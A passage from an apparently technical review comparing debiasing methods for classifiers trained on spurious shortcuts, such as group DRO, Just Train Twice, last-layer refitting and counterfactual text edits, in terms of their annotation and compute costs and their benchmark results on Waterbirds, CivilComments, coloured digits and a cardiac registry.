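| Judging heatmaps (SLIM) | 200 judgements | 15 minutes | Heatmaps and a second training run | What the object looks like |
| Just Train Twice, with usual selection | 19,867 group labels | 25 hours | A second training run for each setting | The suspected feature |
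| Class-balanced refitting | None | None | Refitting one layer | Nothing beyond the class labels |

The 40% comes from timings by Park and colleagues, who measured 0.065 seconds per step for standard training and 0.092 for group DRO. At those rates, their 30,000 steps on CelebA would take about 33 minutes with standard training and 46 with group DRO, so the human work takes far longer than the training. They also list Deep Feature Reweighting as slower than group DRO, because they count the time spent training the original network. A developer who already has that network needs only the last step, which Ye and colleagues rightly treat as requiring little compute.

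Tuning can take more compute than the method itself. Just Train Twice trains a full network for every setting a developer tries, while last-layer methods can reuse the same network.

Rewriting an example costs nearly 100 times as much as labelling one. Workers who revised film reviews earned $7.80 an hour, and each edited example cost about 94 cents. At that wage, a 4.5-second label costs about one cent. But rewriting also protects against words that nobody suspected, which group labels can't do.

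Automatic methods don't require anyone to name a shortcut, but they may leave the developer unsure what they have removed. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, point out that groups inferred from a model's behaviour may not correspond to a real attribute such as colour or gender. Their method uses an image generator to divide each photograph into separate concepts and trains a simple classifier on them. It then treats the concepts that affect this classifier most as spurious, and runs group DRO on the resulting groups. A concept is easier to inspect than a list of misclassified photographs, but the concept with the largest effect could be the bird itself, and the method includes no human check for this mistake.

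### Shortcuts that are few, known and strong

The usual benchmarks may overstate how well both approaches work in practice. Each one tests a feature, or a short list of identities, that researchers already know about, so methods with group labels can target the right one from the start. Automatic methods benefit because the shortcuts are strong enough to show up clearly in a model's mistakes.

The gap between two debiasing methods can depend on the strength of the shortcut. Park and colleagues trained models on coloured digits in which colour matched the label 80% to 99% of the time. At 80%, group DRO and their own method had almost the same worst-group accuracy, 73.1% and 73.6%. At 99%, group DRO fell to 38.7% and their method fell to 56.0%.

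Scores also depend on how the groups are defined. One version of CivilComments counts eight identities separately, and another separates comments only by whether they mention any of them. Park and colleagues' method scored 74.0% on the first and 82.9% on the second. LaBonte and colleagues note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, so differences of a point or two on that dataset may have little to do with shortcuts.

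Results on medical records suggest that methods that succeed on the benchmarks may not work as well on other data. Gourabathina and colleagues used GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease, with groups based on age and sex. Standard training already reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. Without group labels, Just Train Twice lowered it to 67.2% and the evidential method to 85.3%, while their own correction raised it to 94.2%. Debiasing can therefore reduce worst-group accuracy when standard training already does well on every group.

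These benchmark tables also leave out most kinds of human help. The tables by Park, Gourabathina, LaBonte, Ye and their colleagues contain no results for edited text or for words marked as evidence. The main studies of edited text used other datasets and mostly compared edits with additional ordinary data. Some direct comparisons do exist. Xuan and colleagues compared judgements of heatmaps with group labels, and Heo and colleagues compared marked image regions with group DRO.

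A fair test would give each approach the same budget on the same dataset. On CivilComments, $1,000 would buy about 1,060 edited comments at the earlier price, or perhaps 100,000 group labels if comments were as quick to label as photographs. An automatic method could spend the money on computation. The test should measure accuracy on comments from other websites as well as on the known groups, because worst-group accuracy alone would favour the method whose annotators had labelled those groups.
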